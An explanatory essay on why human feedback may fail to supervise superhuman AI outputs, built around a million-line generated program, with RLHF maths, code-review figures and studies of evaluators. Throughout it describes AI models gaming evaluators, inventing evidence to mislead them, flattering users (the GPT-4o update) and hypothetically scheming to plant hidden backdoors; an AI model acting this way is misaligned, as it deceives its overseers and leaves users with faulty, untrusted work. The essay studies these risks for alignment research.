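# Why human evaluation of superhuman AI outputs may fail: the case of a million lines of generated code

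## The million-line example and how human feedback trains a model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's opinions of its work. People compare the model's outputs, a second model learns to predict which ones they will prefer, and the first model is then trained to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. Developers use RLHF for goals that are easier to recognise than to write down as a rule, such as a helpful answer or a clear summary. The release of ChatGPT made the method famous. Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats it as one of several stages in training a modern language model.

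This method trains a model to produce work that the people comparing its outputs approve of, which may not be good work if they can't tell good from bad. For a paragraph of advice, the difference between what they approve of and what is good may be small. But researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what people intend, worry about outputs too long or too complex for anyone to judge. Their standard example is a computer program a million lines long.

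### The example and its three questions

The example comes from OpenAI's Superalignment team, which the company formed in 2023 to work out how people could steer AI systems much smarter than themselves. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, the team's first paper, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) imagine a superhuman assistant that generates "a million lines of extremely complicated code" and argue that people could not reliably supervise it. OpenAI's announcement of the paper, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), describes millions of lines of novel and possibly dangerous code that even experts would find very hard to understand. In a third version, from the team's outline of its research problem, OpenAI adds that the AI writes the code "in a new programming language it devised".

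The invented language would make the code harder to review. A million lines of Python is a lot to read, but many people know Python, and there are decades' worth of tools for analysing it. Reviewers would first have to learn the new language, perhaps from a manual the same AI had written, and their usual tools wouldn't work until someone adapted them.

Any of these programs would count as a superhuman output, meaning one that the best available human experts could not have produced and cannot fully check in the time they have. Even a milder case causes trouble. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker supposes that a language model has written an entire code base and points out how many subtle bugs it might contain.

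According to Burns and colleagues, people would be unable to judge whether the million lines of code do what the user intended, whether the model answers questions about the code honestly, or whether the code is safe to run.

Whether a program does what the user wanted is a separate question from whether it is safe to run, and both are separate from whether the model is honest about it. Suppose a company asks for a payroll system. The program might calculate every salary correctly but be unsafe because it leaves the staff's bank details open to anyone who knows where to look. Or it might be harmless but handle overtime in a way the company didn't want. Honesty concerns what the model says about the program, such as its answer when a manager asks whether any part of the system sends data outside the company. Burns and colleagues define honesty as reporting what the model believes to be true,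 so a model could answer honestly, be mistaken, and still hand over dangerous code.

Honesty probably matters most of the three in practice, because people who can't read the code ask the model about it instead. A speaker on the OpenAI Forum contrasted this with today's situation. If a model claims that a simple piece of code multiplies numbers by four when it doesn't, the evaluator (whoever judges the output) knows the claim is false and can penalise it. But when the model claims that code beyond the evaluator's understanding is secure, the evaluator can't tell whether the claim is true.

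### From a comparison to a trained model

RLHF in its present form goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), in which Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and agents that played Atari games. They wanted a method for tasks where a person can recognise the right behaviour but can't demonstrate it. The usual example is a backflip. Few people could write the formula for one, but anyone can watch two short clips and pick the one that looks more like a backflip. About 900 such choices were enough to teach a simulated robot to do one.

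Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended the method to GPT-3, OpenAI's general-purpose language model, and called the result InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote examples of good responses, which the model learned to imitate. Then, for each prompt, a contractor ranked four to nine of the model's responses, and each ranking yielded 6 to 36 comparisons of the form "A is better than B".

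The next step turns those pairs into a number. A reward model, usually a language model with its last layer replaced, reads a prompt and a response and produces a single score r. Training adjusts the scores so that they predict the human choices according to the formula

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

If A and B have equal scores, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 50%. A one-point lead for A raises it to 73%, two points to 88% and three points to 95%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to every score changes nothing. During training, each comparison contributes a loss of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). If the person chose A but the reward model scores A two points below B, the predicted probability of that choice is only 12% and the loss is about 2.13. If the model scored A two points above B, the loss would be about 0.13.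 Training reduces the total loss by bringing the scores into line with people's choices, regardless of whether the outputs they chose were actually better.

In the last step the language model itself changes. It receives fresh prompts, writes responses, and gets a score for each from the reward model, while a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. The quantity it maximises is

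average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where x is the prompt, y the response, π the model in training and π_ref the model it started from. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new model's habits have drifted from the old one's. It is zero when the two are identical, and it grows as the new model favours responses that the old one would rarely have written. The constant β sets the price of drifting. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) used such a penalty to keep a language model close to its starting point, and Ouyang and colleagues used one because a model that optimises too hard against an imperfect score starts to find responses that score well without being good. Their final stage ran on 31,000 prompts with no human labels at all. By then the reward model was standing in for the contractors.

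### Where an evaluator's mistake ends up

Random mistakes do little damage because they tend to cancel out over thousands of comparisons. Christiano and colleagues assumed that a person would answer at random 10% of the time, and built that into the formula. The contractors who trained InstructGPT agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, and the training still worked.

A mistake that evaluators share looks exactly like a preference in the data. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The people watching the video could not judge depth, so they approved of this behavior and trained the robot to repeat it. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick lines to the picture to make depth visible. They concluded that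 performance is "only as good as the human evaluator's intuition about what behaviors look correct".

A hidden fault is one, accidental or intended, that the evaluator does not detect. The objective above, used in the last training step, has an exact solution in which the ideal trained model gives each response y a probability proportional to π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β). If two programs are written for the same request, one sound and one with a hidden fault, training multiplies the odds of getting the faulty one rather than the sound one by e^((r(faulty) − r(sound))/β).

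If evaluators see no difference between the programs, and the reward model therefore scores them equally, that factor is 1 and training leaves the fault exactly as common as before. But the faulty program might look slightly better, perhaps because it is shorter or skips a slow security check, and score half a point higher. With β at 0.25, the factor is then e², so the faulty program becomes about seven times as likely relative to the sound one. A higher β would weaken this effect, but it would also weaken everything the model learned from correct judgements, because the penalty measures only distance from the starting model.

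Real training only approximates this ideal, and a model does not necessarily copy all of its supervisor's errors. When Burns and colleagues trained strong models on labels from weaker ones, the strong models consistently outperformed their supervisors. Still, a reward model can learn about hidden faults only by generalizing from cases where people judged correctly.

All three of the Superalignment team's questions had already been hard to answer for chatbot replies of ordinary length. Ouyang and colleagues noted that their contractors had not written the prompts, so they had to guess what the user intended. The researchers could not measure honesty because they could not look up what the model believed, so they checked whether its statements were true instead. They first asked contractors whether a response was potentially harmful, but dropped the question because answering it took too much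 speculation about how someone would use the text. Their main test of the finished model was also a set of human ratings, which would not expose an error that the raters shared with the people who supplied the training data.

For some tasks, developers can now train models without human comparisons. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which Lambert describes as the newest type of post-training, the reward comes from an automatic check, such as comparing the model's answer to a mathematics problem with a known answer. Code suits this approach because a computer can run a program against tests. The million-line example therefore applies most directly to what the tests don't cover, such as the model's honesty about its own code, which is hard to write a test for.

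### Five thousand hours of reading

Just reading the million-line program would take one person years. Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, studied sets of 371 and 246 programs from the Personal Software Process, in which developers review their own work. They found that a review rate of 200 lines an hour or less was effective. At 200 lines an hour, a million lines take 5,000 hours, or two and a half years for one person working 40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year. Nobody reads code attentively for eight hours a day, and a reviewer who managed two would need about ten years.

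AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* puts the upper limit on review speed at 500 lines an hour, and even at that rate a million lines would take 2,000 hours. It also advises against giving a reviewer more than 400 lines at once, because reviewers find defects less effectively when they have more code in front of them. A million lines would have to be split into at least 2,500 portions to stay within that limit.

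A careful evaluator would need 10,000 hours to make one comparison, because it involves reading two programs. The people who compared video clips for Christiano and colleagues took three to five seconds. A data set the size of InstructGPT's, with 33,000 prompts and at least four programs to rank for each, would take at least 660 million hours to read. No developer would attempt this. Evaluators would instead skim the code, run the program to see if it seemed to work, or read the model's own summary, and the reward model would learn from those judgements.

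Even the full 5,000 hours of review could miss many defects. At the recommended pace, the reviewers in Kemerer and Paulk's data found more than half of the defects but may have missed a large minority, and they were reviewing programs they had written themselves.

Reading line by line can also miss the many faults that come from how separate pieces of code interact. Suppose one function deletes a customer's files and relies on its caller to check the customer's identity first. The login page performs that check, but half a million lines later, a backup tool calls the function directly without it. A reviewer could have good reason to approve each of the three pieces and still pass a program that lets strangers delete files. To catch the problem, the reviewer would have to remember an unstated assumption in code they read months earlier.

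The number of possible combinations of parts grows much faster than the program does. A million lines divided into pieces of 200 lines gives 5,000 pieces, but about 12.5 million pairs of pieces. Checking each pair for one minute would take about 208,000 hours, and some faults appear only when three or more pieces interact. Most pairs in a well-designed program do not interact, because engineers divide programs into parts that communicate only through narrow, documented channels. Companies do run million-line systems that no single employee has read in full, but they can do so because somebody understood each part when it was written and can often still explain it. When a model generates the whole program, there are no such people to ask.

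### Too much to read and too hard to understand

The example conflates two difficulties. A program may be too long to read in the time available, or too hard to understand however long someone spends on it. A million lines of repetitive tax tables would be tedious but quite easy to follow. Forty lines that coordinate several processors working on the same memory can baffle a good programmer for a week, and a superhuman model might write forty lines that no one can understand.

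Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) make a similar distinction in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They class errors caused by limited time, attention or care as tractable, meaning that better practice within RLHF could reduce them. They class cases where people judge badly even with perfect information and extended time as fundamental, because a full solution would need something other than RLHF. They acknowledge that the boundary isn't sharp, since an evaluator might in principle be able to understand an output fully through a great deal of research, but never have the resources to do it.

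A practical way to tell the two apart is to ask whether more readers would help. They would if the problem is length. A hundred reviewers could read a million lines in 50 hours each, a little over a working week. But each of them would then know one per cent of the program, and the deletion function and the backup tool would probably go to different reviewers. Dividing the reading can therefore turn a program that is merely long into one that none of its reviewers understands. With the invented programming language, more readers would not help even at the start.

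## The argument that human judgement will not be enough

The worry about the million-line program is one case of a more general argument, which has four premises:

1. Training makes a model more likely to produce whatever its evaluators approve of.
2. Evaluators approve of some faulty outputs because they don't detect the faults.
3. As models become more capable, they produce more outputs that evaluators can't judge, so a larger share of their faults escapes detection.
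4. In the training data, approval of an output with a hidden fault looks exactly like approval of a sound one.

The conclusion is that, beyond some level of capability, training keeps raising evaluators' approval without raising the quality of the outputs, and the training signal does not show that this has happened.

Two of these premises follow from how RLHF works: that training rewards approval, and that it rewards undeserved approval as much as deserved approval. Few people would deny that evaluators miss some faults, although only experiments can show how many. The premise about capability is a prediction, and it's easier to dispute because a more capable model also makes fewer mistakes. Suppose an older model writes a faulty program 30% of the time and reviewers catch five faults in six, so that 5% of its programs contain a hidden fault. If a newer model writes a faulty program only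 6% of the time, reviewers could miss half of the faults and only 3% of its programs would contain a hidden one. Users would be better off with the newer model, even though reviewers had become much worse at finding faults.

As models improve, people usually give them larger tasks. A team that trusts a model to write 50-line functions will soon ask it for whole applications, where more mistakes are possible and fewer people can find them.

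### A missing signal or a misleading one

Burns and colleagues make the most cautious version of the argument, concluding that "naive RLHF will likely scale poorly to superhuman models without additional work".

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a co-author of that paper, wrote more bluntly in *Superalignment*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, that "RLHF will predictably break down as AI systems get smarter". He argued that a rater could not tell whether the million-line program contained a backdoor (a concealed way into the system), so RLHF would have nothing to reinforce or penalise. AI companies already had to pay expert software engineers to rate ChatGPT's code, which he saw as an early sign of the problem.

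Ajeya Cotra, who writes about risks from advanced AI, argues in *Without specific countermeasures* (2022) that a model could learn to exploit its evaluators' mistakes knowingly. She imagines a company that trains a model on human feedback across many kinds of work until it can do scientific research by itself. Its evaluators make systematic mistakes, and the model understands these mistakes well enough to see where a false impression would earn more reward than the truth. It then adopts a strategy she calls "playing the training game", making its behaviour look as good as possible and disregarding what people intended whenever that earns more reward. If it ran the company's supply chain, for instance, it might improve the daily efficiency that managers notice and neglect protection against rare, expensive shortages.

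More thoughtful evaluators would help, but Cotra argues that the model would still learn to exploit the mistakes that thoughtful people make. Honesty could at best be rewarded as highly as this strategy, and only if training never included a situation in which the model could detect that dishonesty would get a higher reward.

So Aschenbrenner's rater gives no signal, while Cotra's evaluators give a misleading one, and only a misleading signal makes hidden faults spread.

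Burns and colleagues tested this difference by training simple classifiers on two equally accurate sets of labels for science questions. One set had errors that the classifier could predict, and the other had random errors. The classifiers trained on random errors became much more accurate than their labels, while those trained on predictable errors hardly improved on them. In a more extreme test, they added the weak supervisor's verdict to every question, so that the strong model could copy it. They measured the performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best performance that training on weak labels closes. Adding the verdicts reduced PGR from about 20% to 0.2%.

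The researchers expect future models to be very good at predicting what people will think, and therefore at copying human errors. But when the labels in their own experiments came from real weaker models, the largest students copied their supervisors' mistakes less than smaller students did. The researchers suspect this made their results look better than they would with human supervisors, but nobody has shown that it did.

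None of these authors claims that supervision is hopeless. Cotra assumes that the company takes only basic precautions, but says she chose this as a starting point for discussion, not because she believes it. Aschenbrenner thinks the problem is solvable. He expects AI assistants to help a lot with the million-line program, which he regards as superhuman mainly in quantity. He is less hopeful about ideas that people couldn't grasp at any length. The argument is only about human approval used alone, and it leaves open whether people with better tools could judge the same outputs.

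### Fifty rounds of selection

A misleading signal does more damage the longer training continues, as an invented example shows. Suppose 70% of the programs a model writes are sound, 25% are visibly faulty and 5% have a hidden fault. Reviewers approve 90% of the sound programs, 10% of the visibly faulty ones and 90% of those with hidden faults, which look as good to them as the sound ones. The developer discards the rejected programs and trains the model to reproduce the mix that remains.

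Out of 1,000 programs, the reviewers approve 630 sound ones (90% of 700), 25 visibly faulty ones (10% of 250) and 45 with hidden faults (90% of 50). That makes 700 approvals, so the retrained model's output is

- 630/700 = 90% sound,
- 25/700 = 3.6% visibly faulty, and
- 45/700 = 6.4% with a hidden fault.

Overall, this round of training has worked very well. Programs with hidden faults now make up a slightly larger share of the total, but only because programs with visible faults have nearly disappeared, which raises the share of all the others. The share with hidden faults can't rise above 6.7%, however many rounds follow, because there are always 5 such programs for every 70 sound ones.

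Now suppose that hidden faults win approval 95% of the time, perhaps because the shortcut that causes the fault also makes the program shorter and faster. Each round then multiplies the ratio of hidden faults to sound programs by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.056. After 50 rounds the ratio is

(5/70) × (0.95/0.90)^50 ≈ 0.0714 × 14.9 ≈ 1.07,

which means that slightly more than half of all programs contain a hidden fault.

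| Rounds of selection | Sound | Visibly faulty | Hidden fault | Approved by reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.0% | 25.0% | 5.0% | 70.3% |
| 1 | 89.7% | 3.6% | 6.8% | 87.5% |
| 2 | 92.3% | 0.4% | 7.3% | 90.0% |
| 10 | 89.1% | under 0.1% | 10.9% | 90.5% |
| 30 | 73.4% | under 0.1% | 26.6% | 91.3% |
| 50 | 48.4% | under 0.1% | 51.6% | 92.6% |

The developer sees only the last column, which rises throughout. The model does improve in the first two rounds, but over the next 48, approval rises by less than three points while the share of sound programs falls by almost half.

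The example assumes that reviewers never improve, that nobody reports faults after using the programs, that nothing ties the model to its starting point, and that the model copies the approved mix exactly instead of generalizing from it. The result also depends heavily on whether reviewers approve faulty programs more or less often than sound ones. If they approved 85% of the programs with hidden faults instead of 95%, the same 50 rounds would reduce such programs to about 0.4% of output. Selection therefore amplifies a slight ability to detect faults just as much as a slight tendency to prefer them. This is a serious objection to the argument, but it applies to each type of fault separately. If reviewers are good at catching most types, those types will gradually disappear, while the types that impress reviewers will spread.

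The mathematics applies beyond this example. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, studied what happens when developers repeatedly retrain an image generator on the pictures its users picked. If users choose from a very large number of candidates, each round multiplies a picture's frequency by a factor proportional to e^r, where r is its reward. Retraining for t rounds is then equivalent to RLHF with β, the penalty for drifting from the original model, set to 1/t. In the example, r is the logarithm of the approval rate, so 50 rounds correspond to a β of 0.02. Choosing from fewer candidates slows the process, because picking one picture out of four can make a picture at most four times as common in a single round.

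Ferbach and colleagues also proved that a model retrained only on its own selected outputs eventually produces only the ones with the highest reward. In the example, these are the programs with hidden faults, which make up 94% of output after 100 rounds. Mixing in data from the original source at every round limits this drift and so reduces the effect of the reviewers' mistakes, but it also loses some of the benefit of their good judgement. If half of the training data always came from the original model, hidden faults would level off at about 6%, but 13% of the programs would remain visibly faulty.

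People can approve of a model's answers even when their quality has fallen, as happened in 2025 when an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o too eager to agree with users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* (2025), the changes to training had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding this tendency in check. The company singled out user feedback, which can favour agreeable answers. Its tests before release generally looked good, and the few users who tried the new version seemed to like it. People could recognise the flattery once the model was in wide use because it was visible in the replies. They would be much less likely to notice a security hole in a program they had never read.

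### Error, gaming and deception

Hidden faults can arise from honest error, gaming the measure or deliberate deception. As an example of honest error, a model writing a company's payroll system might try to get holiday pay right but misunderstand leap years and make a mistake that no reviewer spots.

Gaming happens when the model has learned habits that earn approval without making the work better. Reviewers dislike programs that crash during a demonstration, so training might favour code that ignores every error and keeps running. A payroll program written this way could run smoothly in the demonstration and later pay staff the wrong salaries without warning anyone. The model need not have planned this or recognised that the habit is harmful.

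Deliberate deception also requires the model to know about the fault and conceal it for its own purposes, as when it plants a backdoor to use later.

In an earlier post (2021), Cotra made a similar distinction using the story of an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. The applicants include Saints, who want to help; Sycophants, who will do whatever pleases the child in the short term; and Schemers, who want the company for their own ends. All of them could do equally well in any interview the child could devise. A Saint can still make honest errors, so even a developer who managed to train one would have to worry about hidden faults.

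A model can game its evaluators without any intent to win their approval. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) proves a result about evaluators who see only part of what a system does, as reviewers do when they run a program without reading it. If the behaviour that scores best with these evaluators is not really the best, it must differ from the best behaviour in at least one of two ways. The first is "deceptive inflation", in which evaluators overestimate it by more on average than they overestimate the best behaviour, so it looks better to them. The second is "overjustification", which means sacrificing real performance to avoid being underestimated, like a programmer who spends a week on impressive documentation when there are bugs to fix. Despite the word "deceptive", the proof concerns only which behaviour scores highest and assumes nothing about intentions.

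The argument requires only error and gaming, not a model with a plan. In the worked example, honest error is enough to explain the 5% of programs that have hidden faults at the start. If these programs looked no better than sound ones, they would persist without spreading. Gaming gives them the extra five points of approval that raise their share to half of all output.

This matters because deception is the most disputed of the three. Cotra reports that opinions on misaligned AI range from calling the risk incoherent to expecting almost certain extinction. Optimists often doubt that models will have long-term goals, and expect a model rewarded for honesty where people can check its answers to stay honest where they can't. Someone could share their doubt about goals and still accept the argument about hidden faults. Their expectation about honesty challenges that argument more directly, because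 a model that stayed honest would admit to many of the faults it knew about. It still couldn't report errors it didn't know it had made.

Deception would still make the reviewers' job much harder. If they read a random 5% of a program, they can estimate reasonably well how many ordinary mistakes the rest contains. But they have only about a 5% chance of even looking at a backdoor that is a few lines long in one place, and a model that could predict their habits could put it where they rarely look.

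### Nobody has read all of an operating system

One objection is that people already trust software that nobody has read in full. The Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, is tens of millions of lines long. If people can rely on it without any one person understanding all of it, it isn't clear why a million lines written by a model should be different.

The objection is right that trust doesn't require anyone to read everything, but it leaves out why people trust the kernel. They have used it for years, somebody is answerable for each change, the programmers understood the parts they wrote, and thousands of people made largely different mistakes. AI-written code could have some of these advantages but not others.

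Years of use are as good evidence of reliability for AI-written code as for any other code. If a program fails in 0.3% of runs, the chance of 1,000 runs without a failure is only about 5%, so a thousand clean runs are good evidence that the true rate is lower. That evidence covers only the conditions in which the program ran, and a company that has a model rewrite its software every month has to start counting again after each rewrite. Use is also a poor test for faults that cause no visible failure. Heartbleed, a bug that let attackers read secrets from the memory of web servers, was in the encryption library OpenSSL for about two years before researchers reported it in 2014.

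Developers could feed the failures they discover back into training. Cotra thinks it's very unclear whether a model that had been seeking approval would then correct people's mistakes or get better at hiding such failures.

Accountability for human-written code carries over only partly to generated code. Customers can sue a company over faulty software regardless of who or what wrote it, which gives the company a strong reason to check the code but doesn't give its staff the ability to. When an engineer approves a colleague's change, both of them put their reputations behind it. An engineer who approves generated code without understanding it is vouching for little more than that it passed the tests.

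The original authors' understanding is harder to replace. With generated code, people could ask only the model, and they would need a way to extract the information it has about the code. They could require engineers to understand every part before accepting it, but this would take up much of the time the model had saved.

The loss of independent errors may be the most important difference. If three reviewers each miss a certain fault 20% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, all three will miss it in only 0.8% of cases. If they share a blind spot, the figure stays at 20% however many reviewers are added. The same applies to authors. One programmer in a team of 50 who misunderstands time zones will make that mistake only in the code they write. A single model with the same misunderstanding could repeat it wherever the program handles time zones, and again in the tests it writes for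 its own code.

Human mistakes aren't fully independent either, since programmers read the same textbooks and copy the same examples. And because the time-zone mistake is repeated, somebody who finds it once can search for all the other places where it occurs. But somebody has to find it first, and in RLHF the evaluator has to decide whether to approve the program before anyone has used it.

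## How often people approve faulty work

The argument claims that evaluators approve faulty work and that training a model on their approval makes them approve more of it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested both claims on outputs short enough for the researchers to know which were correct.

### Ten minutes to judge a program

The researchers gave people two kinds of work to judge. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,700 words) and argued for its choice. In the second, a model wrote a Python program to solve a puzzle from APPS, a collection with an average of 34 tests per puzzle. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it matched the verdict of three to five people who had read the passage without a time limit, and a program as correct if it passed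 every test.

For the questions, the researchers trained Llama-2-7B, a small open model from Meta, in two ways. One used a reward model based on human judgements of the same task, and the other used a general reward model based on preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two models' replies.

The researchers trained DeepSeek-Coder-7B on the puzzles. They had too few human verdicts to build a reward model, so they watched how people checked the programs. People mostly wrote two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model whenever its program passed the two easiest tests for the puzzle. This crude reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, almost as high as the 0.63 correlation between different people's verdicts.

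People then judged the models' work from before and after training, on 250 questions or puzzles per task, without knowing which version had produced it. Thirty-five freelancers had three minutes to judge each answer. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Mistaken verdicts, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
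|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The last column covers only the questions that a model got wrong both before and after training, so it compares wrong answers to the same questions. In the first row, people misjudged 58.5% of the answers after training, so they would have done better by reversing every verdict.

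The programmers spent slightly longer on the model's programs after its training than before (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them, but nine of the ten made more mistakes in evaluating them.

The trained model's faulty programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. Evaluators who couldn't follow the logic relied on their own tests, and the programs often passed. In one case, a program passed all of the evaluators' tests but only 26.8% of the puzzle's full set. The untrained model's program for the same puzzle passed 58.3% of the full set, but people easily found its mistake because the layout was so clear. On the reading questions, the trained model became better at inventing evidence, such as statistics that the passage did not contain.

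Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness instead of the flawed rewards. Those models gave more correct outputs and misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed rewards caused the problem, not reinforcement learning in general.

### A model that had not seen the story

In December 2025, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll challenged the claim that ordinary RLHF had produced these results. They argued in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that bugs in the training code could explain much of what the experiment found.

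The code cut each story to about 480 tokens before showing it to the model in training, and it never showed the story to the reward model. When Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened stories, it judged that 86–88% of the shortened ones lacked enough information to answer the question. The model in training therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound correct. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the model gave the same letter, always A or always B, for about 98% of the questions.

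They then gave the full story to both models, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and had it reason before answering. Training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas accuracy in the original experiment stayed near 50%. When they cut the story again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The original effect therefore depended on more than the missing text.

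According to the critics, Wen's team told them it had deliberately left out the missing information to imitate judges who have no time to read a long source. The critics reply that the paper does not mention this.

The critique is convincing about the reading questions, though the critics reran only one of the three set-ups and used no human evaluators. For the puzzles, they found that the experiment's code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. However, they did not retrain that model, and they would be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of the result. People approved between 30% and 47% of the wrong outputs even before RLHF, and the bugs do not affect that finding. The evidence that evaluators miss faults is therefore much stronger than the evidence that training makes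 them miss more.

Neither team tested the case that matters most for the million-line program, where the model has the facts and the judge doesn't. In the original experiment, the model was given only a fragment of the story and the reward model none of it, while in the corrected experiment both were given the whole story. A model given the whole story might have answered honestly even when the judge couldn't check, or it might have used the story to invent better evidence.

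### A score that rises while quality falls

RLHF can also go wrong before anyone misleads a human. If training optimises too hard against the reward model, the reward model's score keeps rising while the quality it is supposed to measure falls. Researchers call this over-optimisation.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human verdicts would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They had it label 100,000 comparisons and trained smaller reward models on most of these labels. They then trained a language model to score well with a small reward model, and used the gold model to score its outputs at each stage.

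The gold score rose at first, reached a peak and then fell, while the small reward model's score kept going up. For reinforcement learning, this formula fitted the gold score well:

gold score = d · (α − β log d).

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained model and the starting model, so it measures how far training has moved the model. The starting model's score is zero. The term α gives the benefit of each unit of distance while the reward model is still a good guide. The term β log d is subtracted from that benefit and grows as training continues, because the reward model becomes a worse guide to the outputs it now has to judge. (This β describes how quickly the reward model fails. It is not the penalty for drifting in the earlier RLHF formula.)

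Setting the slope of the curve to zero puts the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1). The score is back where it started at e times that distance, or about 2.7 times as far. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gold score would be

- 1.00 at d = 1,
- 1.36 at the peak, where d is about 2.7,
- 1.23 at d = 4,
- 0 at d = 7.4, and
- −1.51 at d = 10.

A developer who stopped at 4 would have lost little, but one who continued to 10 would have a worse model than before training, even though its score had improved.

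The researchers also tried a simpler method, in which the model writes n answers and the reward model selects the one it scores highest. For this method, the formula was d · (α − βd), which peaks at α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. They chose the formula using values of n up to 1,000, then tested it with up to 60,000 answers, and its predictions remained accurate.

Gao and colleagues think two kinds of error are mainly responsible. The first is noise. If a reward model's score is true quality plus random error, the top outputs score highly partly by chance. When the error varies as much as the quality does, only half of the apparent improvement is real. Under the simple assumptions they analyse, noise slows improvement but can't make quality decline. They attribute the decline to the second kind of error, which occurs on outputs unlike any the reward model learned from. For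 instance, if longer answers were always better in its training data, it will keep rewarding length after the extra words have stopped helping.

Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the damage, and a larger language model did not increase it. The gold score peaked at almost the same distance for models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, and the gap between the two scores was almost the same for both models. This is some evidence against the premise that more capable models get past their evaluators more often. But it comes from only two sizes of GPT-3, and the researchers warn that their formulas may not hold for models that can manipulate the score deliberately.

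In these experiments, the penalty for drifting from the starting model acted like stopping training early. It did not improve the gold score at any given distance from that model, though the researchers suspect that this result depends on their settings.

Later researchers found the same rise and fall with methods that learn directly from comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits those methods, using GPT-4's judgments as a proxy for true quality. It is less clear how much human data would be enough. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but did not find an explicit law for its effect.

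In this set-up the gold model is right by definition, so the experiment measures how far a reward model departs from its evaluators but not the evaluators' own errors. Gao and colleagues call this omission the main limitation of their work. Developers can keep the reward model closer to its evaluators by collecting new comparisons and retraining it as the language model changes, but this would not correct the evaluators' mistakes.

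### OpenAI's testers had doubts

Chandna and colleagues accept that models in real products have learned to mislead people, but attribute this to training on feedback from users rather than paid annotators. One example is the flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. It added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. According to OpenAI, the updated model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

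Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said before the release that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which none of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured. The company had to weigh a few people's impressions against the good results from its tests and user trial. It released the update, and later described this decision as "the wrong call".

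OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. The problem was clear by Sunday, and on Monday the company began to restore the previous version. In its first public explanation, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

OpenAI published no figures for how much worse the model had become. It had also made several changes at once, so we can't tell from its account how much the thumbs-up reward contributed. But the account does show how a company can overrule an expert's correct warning because unease, unlike approval, doesn't produce numbers.

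### Reviewing code that an agent wrote

The students in Wen's study judged puzzle solutions a few dozen lines long. Professional developers now review much larger changes written by coding agents, AI systems that plan and carry out programming tasks with little supervision. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers about how they do this. Thirteen had at least seven years of programming experience, and twelve worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

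The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked and did most of their checking afterwards. How carefully they checked depended on the job. One developer read and approved every line because colleagues would need to know exactly how the code worked to make decisions. Another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype for a demonstration.

The developers found this code hard to review because they hadn't written it and there was so much of it. One of them spent quite a while working out how to change something as small as a font size. An agent asked to fix one mistake might also change code in several other places, so the developers felt they had to review everything again after each fix.

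Dhanorkar and colleagues identified four shortcuts that developers used to cope:

- They checked the agent's plan and assumed that the code followed it.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed summaries, explanations and the names of functions for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when it used a tool or language they didn't know.

One developer released a feature written in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They had read every line, and the code "looked legit" to them.

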